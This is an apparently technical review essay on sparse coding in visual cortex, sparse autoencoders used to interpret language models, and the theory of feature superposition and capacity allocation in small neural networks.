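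Changing what an animal sees is a better test. Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013), in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, applied three sparse coding models to six kinds of abnormal rearing. In every condition, all three models closely matched the changes in receptive fields that experimenters had reported. Some evidence also supports the competition in the model. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* cites findings that inhibition makes responses in cortex sparser when the stimulus covers more of the visual field. But it also cites reports of dense activity, and notes that there is no obvious absolute standard for how sparse a cortex should be.

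In *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, Berkes, White and Fiser avoided the need for a standard by testing how sparseness changes. They reasoned that if the cortex learns a sparse code, its activity should become sparser with visual experience, as the activity of a sparse coding model did when they trained it. They recorded from V1 in 15 ferrets, aged from eye opening to adulthood, while showing them scenes from a film. All three of their measures of sparseness fell with age.

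They also recorded from three adult rats, awake and under four levels of anaesthesia. The anaesthetic, isoflurane, disrupts connections within the cortex more than the input from the eyes. In the model, weakening the connections between neurons reduces the competition and makes activity less sparse, but activity in the rats became sparser as the anaesthesia deepened. The rat result needs some caution, because anaesthesia also lowers firing rates, and subtracting the same amount from every neuron's rate would by itself raise the main measure of sparseness.

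Sparse coding models don't necessarily predict that sparseness increases during development. Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, simulated a network of spiking neurons that adjust their thresholds to maintain a target firing rate. When the network started with high thresholds and strong inhibition, its sparseness fell as it learned realistic filters. With lower initial thresholds and weaker inhibition, sparseness rose to much the same final level. In Olshausen and Field's original program, sparseness could also rise or fall, depending on the size of the initial basis functions.

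This removes the contradiction with the ferret results, but if sparseness can rise or fall during learning, the direction of change doesn't test the theory unless the starting state is known. The simulations also concern development, so the anaesthesia result needs a separate explanation. The rearing experiments support the idea that V1 learns a dictionary suited to its input, but the evidence that it keeps its activity as sparse as possible is much weaker.

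### The same objective with the neurons on the other side

A sparse autoencoder takes a vector of activations x from a layer of a trained network and passes it through a single hidden layer, whose units researchers call latents:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

In the standard form given by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, training minimises the average of

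‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|.

This is Olshausen and Field's objective with S(x) = |x|.

| | Model of V1 | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | pixels of an image patch, I | activations of a layer, x |
| Dictionary | basis functions φᵢ | columns of W_dec |
| Sparse code | coefficients aᵢ, positive or negative | latents zⱼ, never negative |
| Error | squared difference between I and its reconstruction | squared difference between x and x̂ |
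| Penalty | λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ) | λ Σ \|zⱼ\| |
| Finding the code | neurons compete until they settle | one pass through the encoder |
| Where the neurons are | in the code | in the observation |

The single pass makes a sparse autoencoder fast enough for very large datasets, but it removes the competition between latents. Each latent computes its own weighted sum, regardless of whether another latent has already explained the input. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2025) cites a proof that an encoder this simple cannot achieve the best recovery that sparse coding allows.

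The penalty also makes feature activations too small. Suppose x contains one feature of strength t, along a dictionary direction of length one. The autoencoder then minimises (t − z)² + λz, which gives z = t − λ/2. Every active feature is therefore too weak by λ/2, and a feature weaker than λ/2 gets an activation of zero. To avoid this, many newer designs drop the penalty and either fix the number of active latents or learn a threshold for each one.

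The last row of the table matters most for efficient coding. In the model of V1, the penalty applies to the neurons themselves, so the model predicts how selective they are. In a sparse autoencoder, the penalty applies to the latents, which are not part of the language model, and the language model incurs no penalty when a latent is active. Sparse latents therefore don't show that the language model's neurons are sparse or that its training discouraged neuron activity.

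The better analogy is between V1 and the autoencoder, with the language model's layer corresponding to the optic nerve. V1 receives its input through the relatively few fibres of the optic nerve and spreads it over many more neurons. Similarly, Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders expand the 2,304 dimensions of a layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, into 73,728 latents.

Klindt and colleagues turn the analogy into a three-step argument in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. First, a theorem shows that under certain assumptions, a network trained to classify recovers the variables behind its data up to a linear transformation. Second, sparse coding undoes the linear mixing. Third, interpretability tests check the result, since nobody knows the true features. Klindt and colleagues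 illustrate the linearity with an image model. Adding its representations of a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball approximates its representation of a picture of both. The same isn't true of adding the pictures' pixels.

Klindt and colleagues acknowledge a gap between the first two steps. The theorem assumes that the network has as many dimensions as there are variables, but in superposition it has fewer. The third step assumes that true features are easier to interpret than mixtures of them. That is plausible, but people's judgements depend on context. For example, when picking the odd one out of "apple", "orange" and "android", someone thinking of fruit might choose "android", while someone thinking of operating systems might choose "orange".

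### How many dimensions do sparse features need?

Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, supplies the guarantee for the second step. Let h = Wf, where f holds the values of d features, at most k of them nonzero, and h has m dimensions. A decoder that knows W can search among all the f that fit h for the one with the smallest Σ|fᵢ|. Under suitable conditions on W, this recovers f exactly if m is at least of the order of

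k log(d/k).

The formula comes from a rough count. There are about (d/k)^k ways to choose which k of the d features are active, so specifying the choice takes about k log₂(d/k) bits.

A single fixed linear map needs more dimensions. Random directions in m dimensions overlap by at most about √(log d/m). In the worst case, the errors from all the other active features add up to about k√(log d/m), and keeping this below ε requires

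m ≈ k² log d/ε².

Better choices of directions and readout can't reduce the required width much. Shi and colleagues report a proof by Garg and colleagues that, for small k, any linear readout needs a width nearly quadratic in k. With 100,000 features (d) and ten active at once (k), k log(d/k) is about 92, while k² log d is about 1,150 even before division by ε². The theory leaves constant factors open, so neither number is a usable width, but doubling k roughly doubles the first and nearly quadruples the second. Both depend only logarithmically on the total number of features.

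The quadratic requirement applies to the worst case, in which the overlaps all add up in the same direction. For a readout followed by a ReLU, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that m neurons can handle about √m active features in the worst case, but up to about m/log d when features are active at random.

A trained network may not meet the conditions for these guarantees. Exact recovery by sparse optimisation needs a dictionary in which the directions in every small group are nearly perpendicular to one another. Suitable random dictionaries satisfy this, but training doesn't choose directions at random, and related features may have directions that lie close together. The features must also combine by addition. Klindt and colleagues point out that a sum of vectors for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" is the same whichever shape is blue, so a purely additive code would lose which colour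 belongs to which shape.

Compressed sensing also requires a decoder with a known dictionary, whereas researchers have to estimate the dictionary from activations. The next layer of a transformer does not solve an optimisation problem to read the current one. An MLP layer works much more like the encoder of a sparse autoencoder. The k log(d/k) formula therefore describes what an outside analyst might recover, which could be more than the network can use.

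### From readable features to superposition

Sparse coding gave encouraging early results, making word vectors easier to interpret even before sparse autoencoders became popular. In one experiment that Klindt and colleagues describe, people tried to spot the word that didn't belong in a group. They were right 57 per cent of the time when the groups came from the original dimensions and 71 per cent when they came from a sparse code. In 2023, sparse autoencoders trained on small transformers produced latents for DNA sequences and legal language, and researchers soon scaled the method to large commercial models. There were many more interpretable latents than dimensions, which suggested that the networks stored their features in superposition.

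Finding more interpretable latents than a layer has dimensions is weaker evidence of superposition than it seems, partly because researchers choose the number of latents before training. A layer whose features are only rotated away from the neuron axes has no superposition. But a dictionary with 32 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions can produce more interpretable latents than dimensions, because sparse autoencoders can split one feature into several latents.

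Readable latents can also appear when the network has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) describes sparse autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights. Automated scores of how well a verbal description fits each latent were surprisingly close to those for trained transformers. Text is itself structured, and some of that structure evidently survives a random network. According to the paper, some latents in trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but average scores often don't show how many do.

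Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead. They trained versions on real language-model activations in which part of the autoencoder stayed at or near its random starting values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 for detecting known concepts with a few latents, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for targeted edits to the model's behaviour. The autoencoder's directions may not be fully random, though. In the version that allows them to move, each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. It can still reach a similarity of up to 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to its starting one, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so small movements can pick up real structure. Even so, the result weakens the case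 for treating high scores as proof that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

Researchers can check directly whether a method recovers the true features when they know what those features are. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions, with 20 active on average. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four designs they tested explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of the four recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active latents on each input, recovered 43 per cent. The test is hard because k log(d/k), with k = 20 active directions out of d = 3,200, is about 102, slightly more than the number of dimensions. But TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions when all features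 were equally common, so the task was not impossible.

Theoretical work also supports this. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis by Cui and colleagues in which even the optimal sparse autoencoder recovers the true features only under stringent conditions on sparsity. Other researchers, however, have proved that a modified design recovers the features under an explicit model of the activations. As of 2026, sparse autoencoders are still useful for some tasks, such as monitoring a concept or steering a model's behaviour. But they have done poorly on several practical tasks, and training one twice from different random starting points can give different features. Researchers have developed alternatives that imitate a layer's computation or decompose its weights, and some have gone back to interpreting neurons directly.

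The random baselines show only that a readable dictionary is poor evidence for superposition, so language models may still have it. Testing for superposition directly is much easier in small networks trained on artificial data, because the experimenter knows the features in advance.

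## When does a shortage of neurons lead a network to superpose features?

Elhage and colleagues showed experimentally that small networks trained on artificial data superpose features when they have fewer dimensions than features and the features are rare and similar in importance. If the features are common, a network of the same size represents the most important ones and drops the rest. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) derives the exact conditions for a simplified network. Neither model penalizes activity or connections, so the results show the effect of limited width alone.

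### Compressing features and reading them back

In Elhage and colleagues' toy model, a network receives the values f of d features, squeezes them into m dimensions, with m smaller than d, and has to reconstruct them:

h = Wf and f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of the matrix W is the direction wᵢ of feature i, and the network uses the same directions to store the features and to read them. The bias b can supply the average value of a feature that the network has dropped. A negative bias can instead cut off small amounts of interference. Training minimises the average of

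Σᵢ Iᵢ(fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others, and then takes a random value between 0 and 1.

In the first experiments, each network had 5 dimensions in which to represent 20 features. Each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it, and p was the same for all of them but varied from one network to the next. When every feature was always present, the network gave each of the 5 most important features its own dimension and did not represent the other 15. When features were rarer, the network represented more than 5. The less important features shared dimensions first, in pairs with opposite directions. As features became rarer still, the arrangements became more crowded and gradually included the most important features too. A feature can therefore have its own dimension, share dimensions with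 others, or not be represented in the layer at all.

Superposition depends on the ReLU. Without it, the network represented only the top 5 features, however rare the features were. In a linear network, a feature causes an error in the reading of any feature whose direction overlaps with its own, even when no other feature is present. As features become rarer, the benefit of representing one and the interference it causes shrink in the same proportion, so superposing features never becomes worthwhile. With a ReLU, as in the earlier two-feature example, features with a negative overlap interfere only when both are present. The chance of that falls as p², while the benefit falls only as p.

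The same example, with zero as the output for a dropped feature, shows how importance enters. If the second feature is V times as important as the first, dropping the second costs pV, dropping the first costs p, and sharing costs p²(1 + V). Sharing is therefore best when

p < min(1, V)/(1 + V).

For two equally important features, the limit is one half, as before. If one feature is ten times as important as the other, the limit is one eleventh.

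Elhage and colleagues trained networks on a two-feature problem of this kind, with importance ratios from 0.1 to 10 and p from 1 down to 0.01. They found sharp boundaries between the three outcomes, much as their calculation predicted. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath solved the problem exactly for a network without the bias. He found that some boundaries are gradual, and that there is a further outcome in which two common and important features get nearly the same direction and the network confuses them.

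### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

To see how features share space, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They measured the fraction of a dimension that each feature gets, which Scherlis and colleagues call its capacity:

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)².

The sum includes j = i, so a feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. Any overlap increases the denominator and lowers the capacity. For three unit vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane, each pair has an overlap of −1/2, so each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The capacities in a layer add up to at most its number of dimensions.

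The measured capacities clustered at a few fractions, each of which belongs to a geometric shape:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Opposite pairs were the main arrangement over a wide range of p. A layer of 30 dimensions contains many such groups in mutually perpendicular subspaces, so a feature interferes only with the few others in its own group. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) have since proved in *Spectral Superposition* that once the features use up all the capacity in this toy model, each must lie within only one of these subspaces.

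The shapes change when features differ. Five equally rare features in two dimensions form a pentagon. If one becomes rarer, the others move towards it. Beyond a certain point, the network drops that feature and arranges the remaining four in two opposite pairs. Features that tend to occur together get perpendicular directions if there is room, whereas features that never occur together tend to get opposite directions, where their interference does least harm. If two features always occur together and the network has room for only one, it represents their sum. Elhage and colleagues thought some of this geometry "too elegant to be true" and probably in part a peculiarity of the toy model.

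### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis and colleagues chose a network simple enough to solve on paper. Its task is to compute a weighted sum of squares,

y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ²,

where xᵢ is the value of feature i and vᵢ its importance. The network has fewer neurons than there are features. Each neuron squares its input, and the output is the sum of these squares plus a constant, |Wx|² + b.

The features are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and the same fourth moment k, the average of xᵢ⁴. (In the bounds for sparse recovery, k stood for the number of active features.) For such variables the fourth moment equals the kurtosis, which is high when most of the variance comes from rare, large values. A normal distribution has k = 3. With the best choice of b, the expected squared error is

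(k − 1) Σᵢ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where the second sum runs over all pairs with i ≠ j. The first term is the error in the features' own contributions. The second is interference. A neuron that receives two features and squares their sum also produces the product xᵢxⱼ, which isn't part of the target. The larger k is, the more the first term outweighs the second, and the more overlap is worth tolerating.

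By the definition of capacity, the squares of feature i's overlaps with all the others add up to |wᵢ|⁴(1/Cᵢ − 1). Choosing the best length for each direction then gives the amount by which a capacity of Cᵢ lowers the loss:

benefit = (k − 1)²vᵢ²Cᵢ / [2 + (k − 3)Cᵢ].

The threshold at 3 comes from the denominator. If k is above 3, the denominator grows with capacity, so each further increase in a feature's capacity lowers the loss by less than the one before, and it makes sense to spread capacity over several features. If k is below 3, each further increase lowers the loss by more. Giving two equally important features half a dimension each then lowers the loss by less than giving one of them a whole dimension, so the best solution gives the m most important features a dimension each and drops the rest. If k is exactly 3, the reduction in loss is proportional to capacity, so the loss is the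 same however equally important features share the dimensions.

With diminishing returns, all the features that share must have the same marginal value. If a little more capacity were worth more to one feature than to another, moving some across would lower the loss. The marginal value of capacity here is

2 × [(k − 1)vᵢ / (2 + (k − 3)Cᵢ)]²,

so the quantity in square brackets must be the same number, λ, for every feature that shares. Solving for the capacity gives

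Cᵢ = [(k − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2] / (k − 3),

where λ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to m. If the formula gives 1 or more, which happens when vᵢ ≥ λ, the feature gets its own dimension. If it gives zero or less, which happens when vᵢ ≤ 2λ/(k − 1), the network drops the feature. Features of intermediate importance share. The equal-value rule, though not this formula, holds well beyond the quadratic network. Scherlis and colleagues needed only two assumptions to derive it: more capacity never makes the loss worse, and some set of weights can achieve every permitted division of capacity.

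The threshold limits how often a feature can be present. Suppose a feature is present a fraction p of the time, with the values +a and −a equally likely, and is otherwise zero. Its variance is pa², so a variance of 1 requires a = 1/√p. Its fourth moment, k, is then pa⁴ = 1/p, so sharing can help only if p is below one third. This limit also depends on the values the feature takes when it is present. If they are spread evenly between −a and a, then k = 9/(5p) and the limit on p rises to 0.6. If they follow a normal distribution, k = 3/p, and any p below 1 is enough.

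### Six features and three neurons

Suppose six features compete for three neurons and k = 10, so that a feature with the values plus, minus or zero would be present a tenth of the time. Five of the features have importance 1 and the sixth has importance V. The formula gives these capacities:

| Importance of the sixth feature (V) | Its capacity | Capacity of each of the other five |
|---|---|---|
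| 0.32 or less | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 1.875 or more | 1 | 0.40 |

When all six features are equally important, sharing dimensions gives an expected loss of 9.8, compared with 27 for giving three features a dimension each and dropping the other three. The sixth feature gets its own dimension if it is at least 1.875 times as important as each of the others, which then share the remaining two dimensions. The network drops it if it is at most 10/31 times as important. As features become rarer, these two thresholds approach 2.5 and 0, so a feature 2.5 times as important as each of the others gets its own dimension however rare the features are.

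Networks that Scherlis and colleagues trained on this task divided their capacity much as the formula predicts. Replacing the squares with ReLU, or with its smoother relative GELU, changed the boundaries but not the general pattern. The reconstruction network of Elhage and colleagues differed somewhat. With six features in three dimensions, it kept capacities near 1/2 over a wide range, and features shared dimensions even when one was orders of magnitude more important than the rest. Small groups of features suit its task better, whereas in the quadratic network all the features that share dimensions form one large group. If the groups are small, some rotation of the axes will leave each neuron with only a few features, which is impossible with one large group.

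A capacity of 1 doesn't guarantee a monosemantic neuron. Rotating the hidden layer doesn't change the output of the quadratic network, which depends only on the length of Wx, or that of the basic reconstruction network, whose hidden layer is linear. For both networks, the theory therefore predicts which features get their own dimension, but not whether that dimension lines up with a neuron.

### How close is this to water-filling?

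Efficient-coding models also divide a limited budget among signals, and their standard solution is water-filling. *Sub-Modularity of Waterfilling with Applications to Online Basestation Allocation* (2014) describes the usual problem, in which several channels with noise levels Nᵢ share a total power P, and the aim is to maximise Σ log(1 + Pᵢ/Nᵢ). The best allocation is Pᵢ = ν − Nᵢ, or zero where the noise exceeds ν. *Synchronized amplification of local information transmission by peripheral retinal input* explains the name by comparing the allocation to pouring power into a basin whose depth varies with the noise. The surface settles at a constant level, which is ν. With noise levels of 1, 2 and 6 and a total power of 3, ν is 3, so the channels get 2, 1 and 0.

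Neuroscientists use problems of this kind to model sensory systems. *Closed-loop estimation of retinal network sensitivity reveals signature of efficient coding* (2016) models a retina that transmits as much information as it can within a limit on its total output power, which stands for metabolic energy use. *Variance predicts salience in central sensory processing* models a population of neurons that divides a fixed output power among the stimulus features it encodes.

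The rule of equal marginal value applies in both settings, since one more unit of power is worth 1/(Nᵢ + Pᵢ) = 1/ν in every active channel. For k above 3, the match is closer than that. The capacities in the quadratic network are exactly those that maximise

Σᵢ vᵢ log(1 + (k − 3)Cᵢ/2)

for a fixed total, with a ceiling of 1 on each. In other words, the network divides its dimensions just as water-filling would if each channel counted in proportion to its importance and no channel could take more than a fixed amount.

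The two problems otherwise only resemble each other. The network minimises squared error, and the benefit of capacity is a ratio rather than a logarithm, so it can't be interpreted as bits of information. *The Game of Marginal Utilities* (2026) studies another allocation problem whose payoff is a ratio and calls the analogy "structural rather than literal". Water-filling also has no counterpart to the all-or-nothing solution for k below 3, because a channel with Gaussian noise always has diminishing returns. Most importantly for efficient coding, the retinal model limits power, whereas the toy networks limit the number of dimensions and place no limit or penalty on how strongly neurons respond. The shared mathematics is therefore no evidence that saving energy leads to superposition.

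### What a cost on activity would change

Elhage and colleagues discuss energy only in connection with the brain. A linear readout works equally well whether a code is aligned with the neuron axes or rotated away from them, and they cite the hypothesis that energy use leads the brain to favor the aligned code. They add that, apart from energy, a feature that needs nonlinear processing benefits from having its own neuron, because neurons are the units that apply nonlinear functions. In their toy models, a penalty on hidden activity removed superposition but increased the loss.

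They also consider what would happen if computation, rather than the number of neurons, were scarce. Suppose only the neurons active on a given input used computation. Replacing a polysemantic neuron with a separate neuron for each of its features would then take about the same computation and remove the interference. Elhage and colleagues therefore predict less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which run only some blocks of their neurons on each token. Their preliminary comparison favoured dedicated neurons, with superposition becoming as good only in the limit. But Shi and colleagues point out that the comparison came without numbers or a protocol, and they found no direct test of the prediction. If the argument is right, the rare features that favour superposition when neurons are scarce would favour monosemantic neurons when activity is scarce instead.

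### Storing features and computing with them

A layer of a real network has to compute new features as well as store existing ones. Its inputs may already be in superposition, and it may have fewer neurons than nonlinear functions to compute. *Compressed Computation* (2025) treats these as separate problems because either can occur without the other.

Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Since |f| = ReLU(f) + ReLU(−f), an exact solution takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features exactly. Each neuron served one feature when features were common, but when they were rare, the network approximated the function for more features than it had neurons, and many neurons became polysemantic. Even then, some neurons in the same network could stay monosemantic, usually those serving the most important features.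 Many of the other neurons had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for one or more secondary features. Such a neuron looks monosemantic if one examines only its strongest responses. Because the hidden layer needs its ReLUs for this task, the result concerns individual neurons, not just dimensions.

In theory, a network needs far more width to compute features than to store them. If the number of features active at once stays fixed, the width needed to store d features grows only as log d. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first lower bound for computing. They considered a network that, with suitable weights, can produce any chosen list of d′ new features, each of which is present when two particular input features both are (a logical AND). A list of d′ outputs can be ordered in d′! ways, and each order requires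 different weights. The weights must therefore hold about log₂(d′!) bits, which is roughly d′ log₂ d′. A layer of width m has about m² weights, so with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, m must be at least on the order of √(d′ log d′).

| Task, with a fixed number of features active at once | Width, leaving out constant factors |
|---|---|
| Store d features | log d is enough |
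| Compute any chosen list of d′ ANDs | at least √(d′ log d′); √d′ × log d′ is enough |
| Compute all pairwise ANDs of d features, each on its own input axis | (log d)⁸ is enough |
| The same, with the inputs in superposition | √d times logarithmic factors is enough |

For a million features, log₂ d is about 20, while √(d′ log₂ d′) is about 4,500. These formulas omit constants, so neither number is a usable width, but the gap between them grows with the number of features. The lower bound also implies that a network of width m can compute at most about m²/log m features, even if it can store more.

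The last two rows come from *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) and seem to break Adler and Shavit's bound. There are about d²/2 pairwise ANDs of d features, and a width of √d is far below the square root of that number. Shi and colleagues explain that the tasks differ because computing all the pairs is one fixed function, so the weights don't have to encode which pairs to compute. They also warn against using the third row as a practical estimate, since (log₂ d)⁸ is about 25 billion when d is a million.

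Adler and Shavit's simplest construction lets different ANDs share neurons. It assigns each AND a random set of neurons and connects both of the AND's inputs to every neuron in the set. Each neuron has a bias of −1, so it outputs 1 if both inputs are present and 0 otherwise. The sets overlap slightly, which causes some false responses, but averaging the outputs of each set and applying a threshold removes them. Adler and Shavit report that later work found the same technique in small networks trained in the ordinary way.

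However, a shortage of neurons doesn't always lead trained networks to compute in superposition, even when features are rare. It can depend on how error is measured. Shi and colleagues recount a series of experiments in which networks with 50 neurons had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 rare features. In the first study, by Braun and colleagues, the network had a lower loss than one that computed 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested that features were sharing neurons. Bhagat and colleagues then found that the set-up had mixed a little of the other features into each target, and that the advantage vanished without this mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained networks on the unmixed task. With squared error, the network computed half the features and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, the features shared neurons, with each feature using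 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron helping to compute 10 to 12 features. A higher power penalises one large error more than several small ones with the same total square, so ignoring a feature adds more to the loss.

### What real networks may lack

The toy models start with a known list of features, each with a fixed importance. Nobody has such a list for a language model, and the loss measures only how well the model predicts text. To apply the equal-value rule to a language model, researchers would first have to identify its features, then measure how much the loss falls as each gets more capacity.

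Most of the results also assume that features occur independently and combine by addition. Real features often occur together, and some may not be single directions. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish features that share dimensions only because they seldom occur together from features that share them because they are related. The days of the week, for example, are related features whose arrangement can represent their order. Both kinds of sharing count as overlap in the capacity formula. Adler and Shavit's bounds apply to features that are either present or absent, and the width of their construction grows exponentially with the number of features active at once.

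A real layer may not be short of neurons either. Neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough for every feature, so finding polysemantic neurons doesn't show that a layer has too few.

Finally, the theory describes the best solution, which training may not reach. In one experiment on small networks with ReLUs in the hidden layer, Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks at each setting and kept the one with the lowest loss, which would be too expensive to do with a large language model.

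## Does information theory predict how densely a network packs its features?

Information theory gives a limit on how many features a layer can hold, and small networks trained on artificial data roughly follow that limit. But the theory can't predict what a single neuron responds to, because rotating a code changes the neurons' responses without changing the information they carry. The most direct attempt to explain polysemanticity with information theory is *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024).

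### How few neurons would be enough?

Marshall and Kirchner compare the information in the features with the information that the neurons can carry. Suppose each of n features is zero with probability S, independently of the others, and otherwise takes a random value containing H bits. Saying which features are present takes

n[−S log₂ S − (1 − S) log₂(1 − S)]

bits, and giving their values takes another n(1 − S)H bits on average. If each neuron also carries H bits, m neurons carry mH. Setting this equal to the information in the features gives the smallest possible number of neurons per feature:

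R = m/n = 1 − S + [−S log₂ S − (1 − S) log₂(1 − S)]/H.

For S = 0.9 and H = 16, the last term is 0.469/16, or about 0.03, so R is about 0.13. Each neuron then has room for nearly eight features.

| Probability that a feature is zero (S) | R for H = 4 | R for H = 16 | R for H = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.013 |

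Marshall and Kirchner approximate R by 1 − S when H is 16 or 32. The approximation gets worse as features become rarer, because a growing share of the information specifies which features are present. At S = 0.99 and H = 16, the exact value of R is 50 per cent higher than 1 − S.

Marshall and Kirchner compared the formula with the toy networks in which Elhage and colleagues compressed 400 features into 30 dimensions. They found that it fit well except in "sticky" stretches, where the number of dimensions per feature stayed near 1 or 1/2 (the value for features stored in opposite pairs) while the formula's prediction kept falling. They describe the codes in these stretches as highly robust but suboptimal.

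Elhage and colleagues had already published these data, so the formula didn't predict them in advance. But it does more than redescribe them, because Marshall and Kirchner derived it without fitting anything to the data, and the choice between 16 and 32 bits hardly matters. The formula doesn't predict the sticky stretches, which depend on geometry, or explain why a network should reach the limit. The limit applies to error-free codes with any encoder and decoder, whereas the toy networks have a linear encoder, tolerate errors and drop some features altogether. The data also cover only part of the range, because with 400 features and 30 dimensions the measured value can hardly fall below 30/400, or 0.075, which the formula reaches at an S of about 0.94.

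*Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) uses compressed sensing to estimate that rare features need (1 − S) ln[1/(1 − S)] dimensions each. This gives 0.23 at S = 0.9 and 0.046 at S = 0.99, two to three times the values of R for H = 16. Because this estimate and R fall in a similar way as features become rarer, a general fall in a network's dimensions per feature is weak evidence that it has reached the information-theoretic limit.

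### Bits, dimensions and precision

Suppose that exactly 10 of 1,000 features are active. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten, so identifying the active set takes about 78 bits. If each active feature also has a 16-bit value, the total is about 238 bits, which would fit in 15 neurons of 16 bits each. If the features are only present or absent, the 78 bits would fit in five such neurons.

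We therefore can't infer a network's capacity from its number of neurons without knowing their precision. Shi and colleagues point out that with unlimited precision, a finite number of dimensions doesn't limit the number of distinguishable messages. If each neuron's output lies between −A and A, and outputs must differ by at least δ to be told apart, m neurons can distinguish at most (1 + 2A/δ)^m messages. A single neuron with 78 bits of precision could identify which ten features are active.

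Such a neuron would store the features as digits of one long number, and the next layer would have to unpack them. Reading features as directions takes more dimensions. Ignoring constant factors, the leading term of the recovery bound for this example is about 46 dimensions for sparse optimisation and about 690 for a fixed linear map in the worst case. A network with simple readouts is therefore unlikely to reach the lower limit of fifteen neurons.

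Marshall and Kirchner suspect that codes near the limit are hard to interpret. They describe a task in which a network must compute gˣ mod p, the remainder when gˣ is divided by a prime p. If the final layer keeps only this remainder, nobody knows an efficient way to recover x from it. But that layer could still have one monosemantic neuron for each binary digit of the remainder, so a code can be hard to decode without being polysemantic.

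### Why noise calls for redundancy

Real networks also have to cope with noise. Marshall and Kirchner's example is dropout, a training method that sets a random fraction D of a layer's neurons to zero on each input. If a code has no redundancy, each dropout layer destroys a fraction D of the remaining information. Out of an initial capacity C, only

C(1 − D)^N

survives N such layers. With a redundant code, each layer can repair the damage before passing the message on, so the capacity stays at about C(1 − D) however many layers there are. For D = 0.2 and ten layers, the redundant code keeps 80 per cent of C and the other keeps 11 per cent. Marshall and Kirchner trained a deep network to preserve information despite dropout, and found that the information didn't decay exponentially from layer to layer.

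They infer that noise discourages monosemantic codes, in which losing one neuron can mean losing one feature. This doesn't follow from noise alone. With four neurons and two features, each feature can have two neurons to itself. All four are monosemantic, and losing any one does no harm. With only three neurons, the layer can instead output

f₁, f₂ and f₁ + f₂.

Any two of these outputs determine both features, so the layer can again lose one neuron, but the third neuron is now polysemantic. Noise makes redundancy necessary, and when neurons are scarce, mixing features is the efficient way to provide it.

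The three-neuron code works only if the outputs show the next layer which neuron was dropped. Marshall and Kirchner's proof ensures this by reserving zero for dropped neurons. But neurons that represent rare features output zero most of the time. If the three outputs are 0, 0 and 1, either feature could be the one present.

### What the eigenspectrum can measure

Marshall and Kirchner estimated redundancy in trained networks from the eigenspectrum of the activations, which is the list of variances along the activations' principal components in decreasing order. The spectrum is flat if all neurons vary equally and independently, whereas a few components hold nearly all the variance if most neurons repeat a few signals. Many measured spectra approximately follow a power law, in which the variance of component k is proportional to k^(−α). A larger α means a more redundant code.

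Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) found in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* that α was close to 1 in the mouse visual cortex. They interpreted this as a compromise between efficiency, which favours a flat spectrum, and robustness, which favours a steep one. For inputs as complex as natural images, an α below 1 implies that tiny changes in the image can cause large changes in the response. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* also reports an α close to 1 in the macaque, though from only 166 neurons, compared with about 10,000 in the mouse.

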